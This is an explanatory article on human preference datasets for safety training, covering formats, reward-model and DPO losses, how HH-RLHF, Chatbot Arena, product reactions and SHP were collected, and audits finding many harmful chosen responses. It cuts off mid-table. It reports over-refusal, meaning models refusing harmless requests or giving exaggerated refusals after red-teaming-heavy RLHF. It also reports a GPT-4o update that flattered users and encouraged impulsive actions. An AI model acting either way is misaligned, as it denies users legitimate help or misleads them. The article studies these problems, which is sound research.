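# Human preference data for AI safety training: raw and structured datasets

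## What is a preference dataset, and how does it train a model?

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between responses from a language model. Each record holds a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response judged better. Developers train chatbots on these records to make the chatbots more helpful and to keep them from giving harmful answers. People made the judgments in the early datasets, but language models now make many of them.

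Developers use comparisons late in the making of a chatbot. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The resulting model can continue a document, but it rambles. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 and then drifts on to gambling law and plant breeders' rights. All training after this stage is called post-training. It includes training on written instructions and answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference data cover qualities that no program can check, such as style, tact, and whether an answer to a risky question is sensible.

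Preference datasets use comparisons rather than example answers written by experts, mostly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Collecting good comparisons is still expensive, and companies mostly keep their data to themselves. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Many teams without the budget use judgments by AI models or a ready-made reward model instead.

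### One record

Here is an invented record, with nothing in it beyond the minimum.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Can I mix bleach and vinegar to get my bathtub cleaner? |
| Chosen | No. Together they give off chlorine gas, which can injure your lungs. Use one of them, rinse well, and keep the other for another day. |
| Rejected | Yes, the two together clean better than either does alone. |

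A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred to the other. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to a widely used training library, describes two ways to store these pairs. The three-column version gives the prompt and each response its own column, while the two-column version puts the prompt at the start of both responses. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library can recover the prompt from a two-column file by taking the longest opening stretch that the two texts share. An unpaired format has a single response and a true-or-false label for whether it is a good one.

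A record can also include a safety label for each response, which marks it safe or unsafe without comparing it to the other one. The record may name a category of harm (physical injury, in the bleach case) and a severity. It may include separate orderings of the pair for helpfulness and harmlessness, a number for how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, or a written reason. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the more detailed datasets, which has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels for 19 harm categories and three levels of severity, and separate annotations for helpfulness and harmlessness.

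The labels "chosen" and "rejected" record only which of two responses was preferred. As Lambert points out, both responses may be correct, or both wrong. This causes problems when someone converts paired data to the unpaired format, because the usual conversion marks every chosen response "true" and every rejected one "false". Hugging Face warns users to check the absolute quality of each response before converting.

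### From comparisons to scores

The classic way to train on preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them, a second model that gives any response a single score. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses that earn high scores.

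To fit the reward model, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as $A$'s score rises further above the other score.

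In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Write that number as $r_\theta(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters. Let $y_c$ be the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big),$$

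with a natural logarithm, and training minimises its average over the dataset. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose the reward model gives the bleach warning a score of 1.2 and the "yes" reply a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator picks the warning is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. If the record marks the warning as chosen, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If somebody clicked the wrong button and the record has the two responses reversed, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31.

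The flipped record does more damage than the difference in loss suggests. Each pair pushes on the scores with a force equal to the slope of the loss, which here is one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. The correct record pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.27, and the flipped record pushes them together with a force of 0.73, nearly three times as much. If 73 of 100 annotators pick the warning and 27 pick the other reply, the total forces cancel at a score difference of 1, and the scores stop moving. Disagreement therefore makes the gap between the reward model's scores smaller, whether the 27 were careless or had a considered view.

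The Bradley–Terry model assumes that, for a given prompt, each response has one fixed utility value and annotators' choices vary around it (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024). This is a strong assumption for safety data, because a response can be both helpful and dangerous, and a single number combines the two qualities in whatever proportion the annotators happened to weigh them.

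### What a constant hides

Add 10 to both scores in the example. They become 11.2 and 10.2, the difference is still 1, and the probability is still 0.73. Subtract 10 and they become −8.8 and −9.8, again with the same result. In the formula, a constant $c$ added to both scores multiplies every term by $e^c$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r_A + c}}{e^{r_A + c} + e^{r_B + c}} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

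*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the point more generally. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt. If two reward models' scores differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, the models predict exactly the same preferences, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so it doesn't capture whether the chosen response is safe. If both replies in the bleach record recommended the mixture and one added "but open a window", a conscientious annotator would pick that one. The chosen response could then put someone in hospital, yet the loss would treat it just as it treated the good warning. A score of zero doesn't mark the boundary between safe and unsafe either. Some developers shift a finished reward model's scores so that they average zero, but the average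 response in a dataset may be harmless or appalling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". To separate safe responses from unsafe ones, developers need other kinds of labels, such as those used to train cost models, which score harm with zero as the boundary.

The later training step may repair this, since the chatbot can write a third response, such as a proper warning, and the reward model may score it higher than either of the two bad ones. That score would have to come from what the reward model learned on other pairs, because neither response in this record is a warning.

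### From scores to a trained model

With a reward model in hand, the last step of RLHF looks for a model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The first term is the average score ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average) of the model's responses to prompts from the dataset $D$. The second is a penalty for differing from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ on those prompts, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text like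 the text it was trained on, and a chatbot that moves too far from the reference model can get high scores for nonsense.

This procedure is laborious, with several models in play and text to generate all through training. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, which trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model. They start from the known solution of the problem above, in which the best model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving that for the score gives

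$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response, and computing it is hopelessly expensive. But it depends on the prompt alone. It is a constant of just the kind that cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the feature that stops comparisons from marking a safety boundary is also what makes DPO possible. Putting the expression into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves

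$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x, y_c) - s_\theta(x, y_r)\,]\big), \qquad s_\theta(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

again averaged over the dataset. The parameters $\theta$ now belong to the chatbot itself. The quantity $s_\theta$ compares how likely a response is under the chatbot with how likely it was under the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, $s_\theta$ is zero for both responses, and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training lowers it by raising the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

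Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. With the two bad bleach replies, this pushes the model towards "but open a window". Lambert describes a common pattern in which both probabilities fall over a whole training run, with the rejected response's falling further. The loss still improves because the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one, but the lost probability goes to responses that aren't in the data. Some researchers suspect that this makes unintended behaviour more likely, though how much it matters in practice is not well known.

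Neither loss takes a harm category, a severity or a written reason as input. Such fields affect training only if someone uses them to choose the pairs or change the loss. For its Llama 2 models, Meta changed the loss by subtracting a margin from the score difference. The margin was larger when annotators judged the two responses to be further apart. The scores in the bleach pair differ by 1, so a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, and training pushes the scores further apart than it would without the margin.

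### Structured is not the same as curated

A dataset is structured when its records have explicit fields for what the annotators judged and on what grounds. It is curated when someone has selected, removed, rebalanced or corrected records after collection. A dataset can be one without the other, although people often use both words to mean good data, as opposed to raw data.

A file containing only prompts and pairs of responses can still be heavily curated. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, classify every response as safe or unsafe, and kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. DPO uses only the prompt and two responses from each resulting record.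 Conversely, a team could label every response it collects with a category, a severity and a reason, then publish everything without removing mistakes or contradictions. PKU-SafeRLHF has detailed labels, but Kumar and colleagues still filtered it for DPO because its chosen responses were often harmful themselves.

(The terms are not settled. Lambert uses "structured preference data" for pairs that a program can build because the task has a checkable form. Ask a model for a poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g, then ask again without that condition, and the first poem can serve as chosen and the second as rejected. No annotator has to read either.)

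Between a raw collection and a structured or curated one lie a handful of operations, which teams combine freely.

| Operation | Applied to the bleach record | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to a common format | The prompt moves into a column of its own | Layout only |
| Filtering | A rule keeps the record or drops it | Curation |
| Adding labels | "Safe" goes beside the warning, "unsafe" and "physical injury" beside the other reply | Structure |
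| Relabelling | A reviewer finds that the annotator picked the dangerous reply, and swaps the two | Curation |
| Collection to a designed balance | The team decides beforehand how many dangerous and how many harmless cleaning questions to gather | The plan, before any record exists |

Converting a dataset to another format often involves a more consequential choice about its contents. For example, PyTorch's *hh_rlhf_helpful_dataset* function loads part of HH-RLHF in a standard layout with "chosen" and "rejected" columns. Renaming the columns doesn't change any judgments, but loading only the helpfulness comparisons determines what a model can learn from the file. Kumar and colleagues also combined two operations, because they had to add safety labels before they could filter on them.

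### Refusal and over-refusal

Much of the argument over safety data concerns refusals, which are responses that decline to do what the prompt asks. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. A common example, used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a model that refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program, because of the word "kill". Training a model to refuse more dangerous prompts can also make it refuse more harmless ones like this.

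Researchers differ on what counts as over-refusal. Say a chatbot answers the bleach question with "I can't advise on mixing chemicals, but here is a safe way to clean a bathtub". *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) classes any reply that offers alternatives without answering the question as an indirect refusal, and counts these together with direct refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores replies from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a shutdown that blocks even safe neighbouring requests or scolds the user. A reply that declines the exact request but gives a useful safe alternative scores only 2. Researchers also differ on which requests are harmless. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, a benign task stays benign whatever text it operates on, so a model that will not translate a threatening letter is over-refusing, though not everyone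 would agree. Refusal rates from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same test, such as XSTest, a set of benign prompts that superficially look unsafe.

Lambert argues that RLHF as a method is not to blame for over-refusal, since the data guidelines also set the balance between safety and usefulness, and that the accepted remedy is to change the training data. The bleach question shows how preference pairs could cause over-refusal. A flat "I can't help with that" should rank above the reply that recommends the mixture but below the warning about chlorine gas. If a dataset only compares refusals with dangerous replies, the refusal always ranks higher, and no comparison teaches the reward model that a useful, safe answer is better.

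## How are raw human preferences collected?

Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for helpful and harmless) has a version of this gap, caused by how people gave their judgments. It is one of the most widely used datasets. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, counted more than 200 models trained on it, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still treats it as a standard benchmark. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the collection process in detail, including the parts they advised others to do differently.

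### Two replies at every turn

To collect the HH-RLHF data, workers typed messages into a chat window and got two replies to each, from either one model or two different ones. The worker picked one reply, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The "prompt" in a record is therefore often the whole conversation so far, including the replies the worker picked earlier.

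Workers did one of two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked the model for any help it could give through text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they deliberately tried to get harmful replies, such as toxic language or help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* one. Anthropic warned the red-teamers that they might see upsetting material and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

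Bai and colleagues wanted to find out whether the training method worked, and they mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They did tell workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they didn't expect anyone to check facts, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The red-teamers received even less guidance. Some asked about violent crimes, while Chehbouni and colleagues found one who asked what the model would write in a bowl of alphabet soup. Bai and colleagues hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. As a result, the records don't show what a worker considered harmful or how serious the harm was.

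### Choosing workers by their writing

Anthropic began with US-based workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, who held the platform's "master" qualification. It also tried the general and international pools, where spot checks suggested considerably lower quality, though it didn't study this systematically. The researchers then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data by then. They judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, put the good ones on a "select" list, and banned a small number whose work was very poor.

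They vetted freelancers from Upwork similarly, and the select group grew to around 30 people, about half from each platform. Upwork allows hourly payment, which made it easier to encourage careful conversations. MTurk pays by the task and its workers were faster, so they still produced 80–85% of the select group's comparisons in a typical week. A second, larger group of MTurk workers mostly did red-teaming and worked less regularly. A model trained on these data largely learns the preferences of a few dozen Americans who write well.

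Bai and colleagues assessed workers' writing but not their choices between replies, because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of replies. Researchers usually check labels by carefully labeling a few items themselves, adding those items to everyone's work, and seeing whose labels match. That works badly when every worker writes a different conversation. Anthropic tried having workers review each other's comparisons instead, and found that people who took on difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the two replies were harder to tell apart. The models also kept changing, so the comparisons changed too.

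So filtering workers by agreement might have excluded some of the best ones. But good writing is only indirect evidence of good judgment. When Anthropic's researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

### The tranches and the released files

Bai and colleagues divide the data into three tranches by the model that wrote the replies, which nearly always had 52 billion parameters. The base tranche came from a language model they had trained to behave as if its prompt were full of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues. For the rejection-sampling tranche, the same kind of model wrote several candidate replies, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the base tranche selected among them. The online tranche came from models already trained with RLHF, which Anthropic replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

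*CLHA* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists the sizes of the files that Anthropic released, so readers can check them against the paper.

| Tranche and task | Count in the paper | Released for training | Released for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, helpfulness | 44,000 | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Base, red-teaming | 42,000 | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Rejection sampling, helpfulness | 52,000 | 52,421 | 2,749 |
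| Rejection sampling, red-teaming | 2,000 | No separate file | No separate file |
| Online, helpfulness | 22,000 | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Online, red-teaming | None | None | None |

The paper's counts match the training files. Including the test files, the release has 169,352 pairs, while the paper's figures add up to about 162,000. The 2,000 red-teaming comparisons from rejection sampling have no file of their own, and the counts alone don't show whether Anthropic left them out or merged them into another file.

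The later tranches were collected because the base data had few replies that the reward model scored highly. Better models write better replies, so comparisons between their replies add data in the high-scoring range, but these comparisons are also harder to judge. A reward model trained on all three tranches predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time on base data, 70% on rejection-sampling data and 67% on online data. Models trained on a mixture of the tranches still beat models trained on an equal amount of base data.

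The red-teaming data got almost none of this improvement. By the paper's counts, 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons come from the base model, the weakest of the models used, so the better reply in a pair is usually only as good as that model could produce.

People who say they trained on HH-RLHF may have used quite different mixtures of its helpfulness and harmlessness data. About 73% of the full dataset is helpfulness data, according to Chehbouni and colleagues. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* uses 34,873 helpfulness pairs and 35,908 harmlessness (red-teaming) pairs, after dropping everything longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Harmlessness pairs therefore make up about half of that training set, nearly twice their share of the full dataset.

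HH-RLHF is a raw collection, but Anthropic filtered it. Workers could indicate in the chat window how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. The remaining data contains no ties and doesn't show whether a worker found the chosen reply slightly better or the other one appalling, so applying a margin like the one Meta used for Llama 2 would require collecting new judgments.

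Some replies were partly written by people. During the online phase, Upwork workers could edit one of the two model replies. When they did, Anthropic discarded the comparison between the two model replies and stored one between the edited reply and its original, assuming the edit was an improvement. This affected less than 10% of the online data.

### Picking the more harmful reply

Red-teamers picked the more harmful reply, so someone has to reverse their choices before training. For the bleach question, a red-teamer would pick "Yes, the two together clean better", but the training file should list that reply as rejected and the warning as chosen.

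This reversal is easy to miss. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the worker as labelling the response "deemed more helpful or harmless, depending on the task at hand", which a reader could easily take to mean that red-teamers picked the harmless one. Anyone who copied the collection method but forgot the reversal would train a model to prefer harm.

Reversing the order of a red-teaming pair corrects the labels but doesn't improve the replies. The chosen reply is the one the worker passed over, and in their outside audit, Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of these replies were also harmful.

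The reversal can't change the conversation either. After each turn, the chat continued from the reply the worker had picked, which in red-teaming was the worse one. Suppose a worker asks for help with a burglary, and one reply declines while the other suggests a way in. The worker picks the suggestion, so both replies at the next turn follow a conversation in which the assistant has already started to help. The turn after that may be worse still. Helpfulness conversations drifted towards better replies instead. At about four comparisons per conversation, only around a quarter of the red-teaming pairs come from a first turn, before any drift.

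Anthropic chose this design so that workers could fully trick the models, because it was also studying attacks for their own sake. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) accompanied a separate release of 38,961 attacks. Bai and colleagues came to think the design was a poor choice for training a harmless chatbot. Many of their earlier RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

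They explain that a model can score very well on red-teaming prompts by learning to recognise harmful requests and reply "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes many different skills. The trained model's harmlessness scores were at the far upper end of the scores in the comparison data, where there was little left to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were still within the ordinary range. They concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

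More red-teaming data of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because a flat refusal was about the best reply in it. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". Beyond the first turn, their models couldn't learn what such a reply looks like, because the workers had kept steering towards the worst reply on offer.

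Combining the two halves raises a related problem. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. To do worse than chance, a model has to score the wrong reply higher fairly consistently, as one would expect if fuller answers tend to win in the helpfulness half and lose in the red-teaming half. Reward models trained on both halves could learn when each kind of reply was appropriate, and larger ones did so more easily.

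Bai and colleagues partly fixed the exaggerated responses by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. That makes it harder to tell how much of the problem came from the direction of the red-teaming choices and how much from the balance between the two tasks. They didn't collect a second dataset with the choices reversed, which would have separated the two causes. They advised others to have workers pick the *best* reply even while attacking the model, but in early trials, workers found it confusing to provoke harm and then select the least harmful reply, and they often made mistakes.

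### Votes, reactions and upvotes

LMSYS, the research group that started the website Chatbot Arena, cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. None of that data is public. Other people give their judgments for free. Arena visitors vote on pairs of replies, chatbot users tap a thumb or a heart, and forum readers upvote each other's comments. The best-known set of upvotes is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP).

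| Source | What the person does | Who writes the replies | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Picks the more helpful of two replies | Models | An order |
| HH-RLHF, red-teaming | Picks the more harmful of two replies | Models | An order, which must be reversed |
| Chatbot Arena | Votes on two replies to their own prompt | Two models, unnamed until the vote | A winner, a tie, or "both bad" |
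| Product reactions | Taps a symbol on one reply, or does nothing | One model | Yes or no, with no second reply |
| SHP | Upvotes comments one at a time | Other people | An order worked out from vote totals |

LMSYS first released Arena votes in 2023, with 33,000 conversations. LMArena (2025), which now runs the site, released about 140,000 more from April to July 2025, in over 100 languages. Each record has both conversations, the names of the models and one of four outcomes. A voter who dislikes both replies can choose "both bad", which HH-RLHF workers couldn't do. This is a kind of absolute judgment, although voters use the same button for a false fact, an ugly table, an unwanted refusal and a dangerous instruction.

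The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for a fourth outcome, so the "both bad" label is often lost when people convert the data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which contains 128,287 of the comparisons, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and either a loss or "both bad" as 0.

Voters judge replies to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, while an outside annotator can only guess. For safety data this is also a weakness, because a voter who wanted a dangerous answer can vote for the model that gave it.

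As in HH-RLHF, the reply a voter picks affects the rest of the conversation. After a vote, the site brings in two new models and gives both the conversation so far, including the winning reply. About 70% of votes come from the first round of a session, though one session lasted 118 rounds. LMArena found that counting the later rounds lowered the scores of every Gemini model, and that Gemini models did better when the earlier replies had come from other Gemini models. A voter's choice can therefore depend on which model wrote the previous turn. Each record includes the full conversation and the round number, so researchers can use first-round votes alone.

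Software generates some of the other fields. A language model tags each prompt with categories such as mathematics or creative writing. When LMArena switched to a stricter model, the share of prompts tagged "instruction following" fell sharply, mostly because of the switch. Anyone who sorts votes by category therefore needs to check which model assigned the categories.

**Product reactions.** In Meta's AI chatbot, users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built a million training examples from these reactions. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, one reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised their share of the training data to 10%. If those 100,000 hearts include no duplicates, they came from roughly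 100 million messages.

A zero in these data usually means the user gave no feedback. They may have disliked the reply, or found it good and closed the app. There is also no second reply to compare, so Han and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability that a reply gets a heart. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this probability can be interpreted on its own, but it measures how likely a reply is to please a user, not whether it is safe. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use one to end a chat warmly.

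Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even correct ones, and the model trained on this feedback sometimes marked down correct refusals. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier barely helped, so Meta's researchers kept them and relied on a separate safety reward model trained on experts' comparisons. Product feedback thus supplemented Meta's paid safety data but couldn't have replaced it.

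OpenAI made a similar addition in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in training. It started withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become too eager to please, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked good alone but together weakened the main reward signal. The thumbs data probably contributed, but OpenAI didn't isolate their effect.

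**Forum upvotes.** Stanford NLP's *SHP* has 385,000 preferences over comments from 18 forums on the discussion site Reddit, including "askculinary", "askdocs" and "legaladvice". Readers upvoted whatever they liked without being asked to compare two comments, and *SHP* built the pairs afterwards from the upvote totals.

Vote totals depend on time as well as quality, because an older comment has had longer to collect votes. SHP therefore includes a pair of comments only when the one with the higher score was posted later. If a comment posted at noon has 40 points and one posted at three o'clock has 100, SHP counts the later comment as preferred because it scored higher in less time. If the noon comment had the 100 points, SHP would leave the pair out, because the lead might come from the head start. The records give the time between the two comments and the ratio of their scores, so users can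 keep only the clearer preferences.

*SHP-2*, the successor, adds the question-and-answer network StackExchange and has 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas. Paying for that many comparisons would be expensive for any company. The preferences are meant to reflect helpfulness, but readers also upvote for other reasons. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which asks an AI judge to predict SHP's winners, tells the judge that people also upvote what they find interesting or entertaining. Voters were not judging harm, even on the medical and legal forums, where following a popular answer could hurt someone.

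## Is the chosen response a safe response?

A comparison is a relative judgment, while safety is an absolute one that a person can make about a single response. Researchers have re-examined HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to measure the share of chosen responses that are harmful, and their results range from 6.6% to 82.2%.

### Four kinds of pair

If someone labels both responses in a pair safe or unsafe, the pair falls into one of four cases.

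| Case | Chosen reply to the bleach question | Rejected reply | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe chosen, unsafe rejected | The warning about chlorine gas | "Yes, the two together clean better" | Avoiding the danger |
| Both safe | The warning about chlorine gas | "I can't help with that" | Being useful while staying safe |
| Both unsafe | "Yes, but open a window" | "Yes, the two together clean better" | Doing somewhat less harm |
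| Unsafe chosen, safe rejected | "Yes, the two together clean better" | The warning about chlorine gas | Giving the dangerous answer |

The last case isn't always a mistake. An annotator whose guidelines mention only helpfulness may be right to choose a response that gives working instructions for something dangerous. The label is then correct as a judgment of helpfulness, and it does harm only when someone trains on it as safety data.

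Pairs with two unsafe responses are harder to reason about, because training on them affects safe replies only indirectly. Suppose a model has only three possible replies to the bleach question: the warning, with a probability of 20%, and "yes" and "yes, but open a window", with 40% each. If the open-window reply is chosen over the plain "yes", DPO raises the weight of the first and lowers the weight of the second. It doesn't change the warning's weight, because the warning isn't in the loss. Suppose training multiplies the open-window reply's weight by $e$ (about 2.72) and divides the plain "yes" weight by $e$. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the open-window reply has 76%, the plain "yes" has 10%, and the warning has 14%, so the probability of a dangerous answer has risen from 80% to 86%.

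The result depends on the model's starting probabilities. If the open-window reply begins at 10% and the plain "yes" at 70%, the same update raises the warning from 20% to 27%, because the update takes more probability from the common reply than it adds to the rare one. Replies in a real model share parameters, so the effects are messier. But in both cases the probability of the safe reply changes as a side effect, even though no one judged that reply.

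There is a little direct evidence on leaving out pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a safety reward model trained partly on PKU-SafeRLHF. In preliminary experiments, adding these pairs made the reward model worse on the researchers' own test set. When the researchers read the pairs, they found little difference in safety between the two responses, so they kept only the 51,166 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. They don't report how much worse the model became. Their model also scores only safety, whereas a reward model for helpfulness needs pairs of two safe responses.

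SafeDPO, a version of DPO that uses safety labels, swaps the two responses when the chosen one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, according to both *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) and *BSO* (2026). *Suan* also reports that SafeDPO discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Pairs with two safe responses keep their order.

### An audit of HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has no safety labels, so researchers have to add them to find out how often the chosen response is safe. Chehbouni and colleagues first read 400 conversations from the harmlessness part to develop a set of categories. They then hand-labelled about 4,200 chosen responses, a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 in that part.

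Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. For example, when one worker called old people a burden on society, the model replied that this sounded a little unfair and offered to talk it over. A further 44.5% were unhelpful, and were harmless only because the model had failed at the task by repeating the question, asking what it meant, or producing nonsense. One model, asked for a list of perverse words, printed a placeholder instead of the words.

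The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. In one conversation, a worker posing as a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man. The chosen reply asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick from, and the rejected one suggests accusing the man of a second killing. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice". The label "chosen" can mislead readers into assuming that somebody found the reply good.

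These percentages are less precise than their decimal places make them look. The paper's authors did the labelling, with one person labelling each response. When they labelled 400 responses a second time, the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given the category sizes, this means the labels matched about 70% of the time. For example, two annotators disagreed about whether a lukewarm comment on Black Lives Matter was harmful or acceptable. The disagreements mostly cancelled out, with 162 responses labelled harmful in one set and 170 in the other, so "a bit over 40%" is a fair estimate of the harmful share.

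The categories may push this figure up. Chehbouni and colleagues accepted the workers' idea of what counted as an attack and checked whether the model refused to engage. Some of the attacks were innocent, such as the question about alphabet soup, and a friendly answer to that has no obvious place in a scheme made up of refusals, failures and harmful replies. We don't know how many responses this affects, but "irrelevant" prompts were common enough to form one of the ten clusters the researchers found when they grouped the red-teaming prompts by topic.

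They also trained a small classifier on their labels and ran it over the whole harmlessness part, which gave a similar distribution. This result is weaker support than it seems, because the classifier learned from the same labels and recognised acceptable responses only 52% of the time.

BeaverTails, an older dataset from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF, has the same problem as HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues report that its own annotators marked 45% of the preferred responses as harmful. Results were better for a small benchmark drawn from Anthropic's data, where 62% of the 58 harmlessness examples were acceptable and 12% were harmful.

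### What small models learned from it

Bad chosen responses matter only if models learn from them. Chehbouni and colleagues tested three models from 2019 to 2023: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked older models because these had gone through little safety training, so any caution they showed afterwards should come from HH-RLHF. They trained each model for one pass on the chosen responses alone, then for two passes on the pairs with DPO.

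The researchers used three versions of the data. The first had only the helpfulness part, and the second had all 160,800 training pairs. For the third, they removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". This removed 6,724 pairs, or about 4%. They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and sampled 25 responses to each prompt.

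| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
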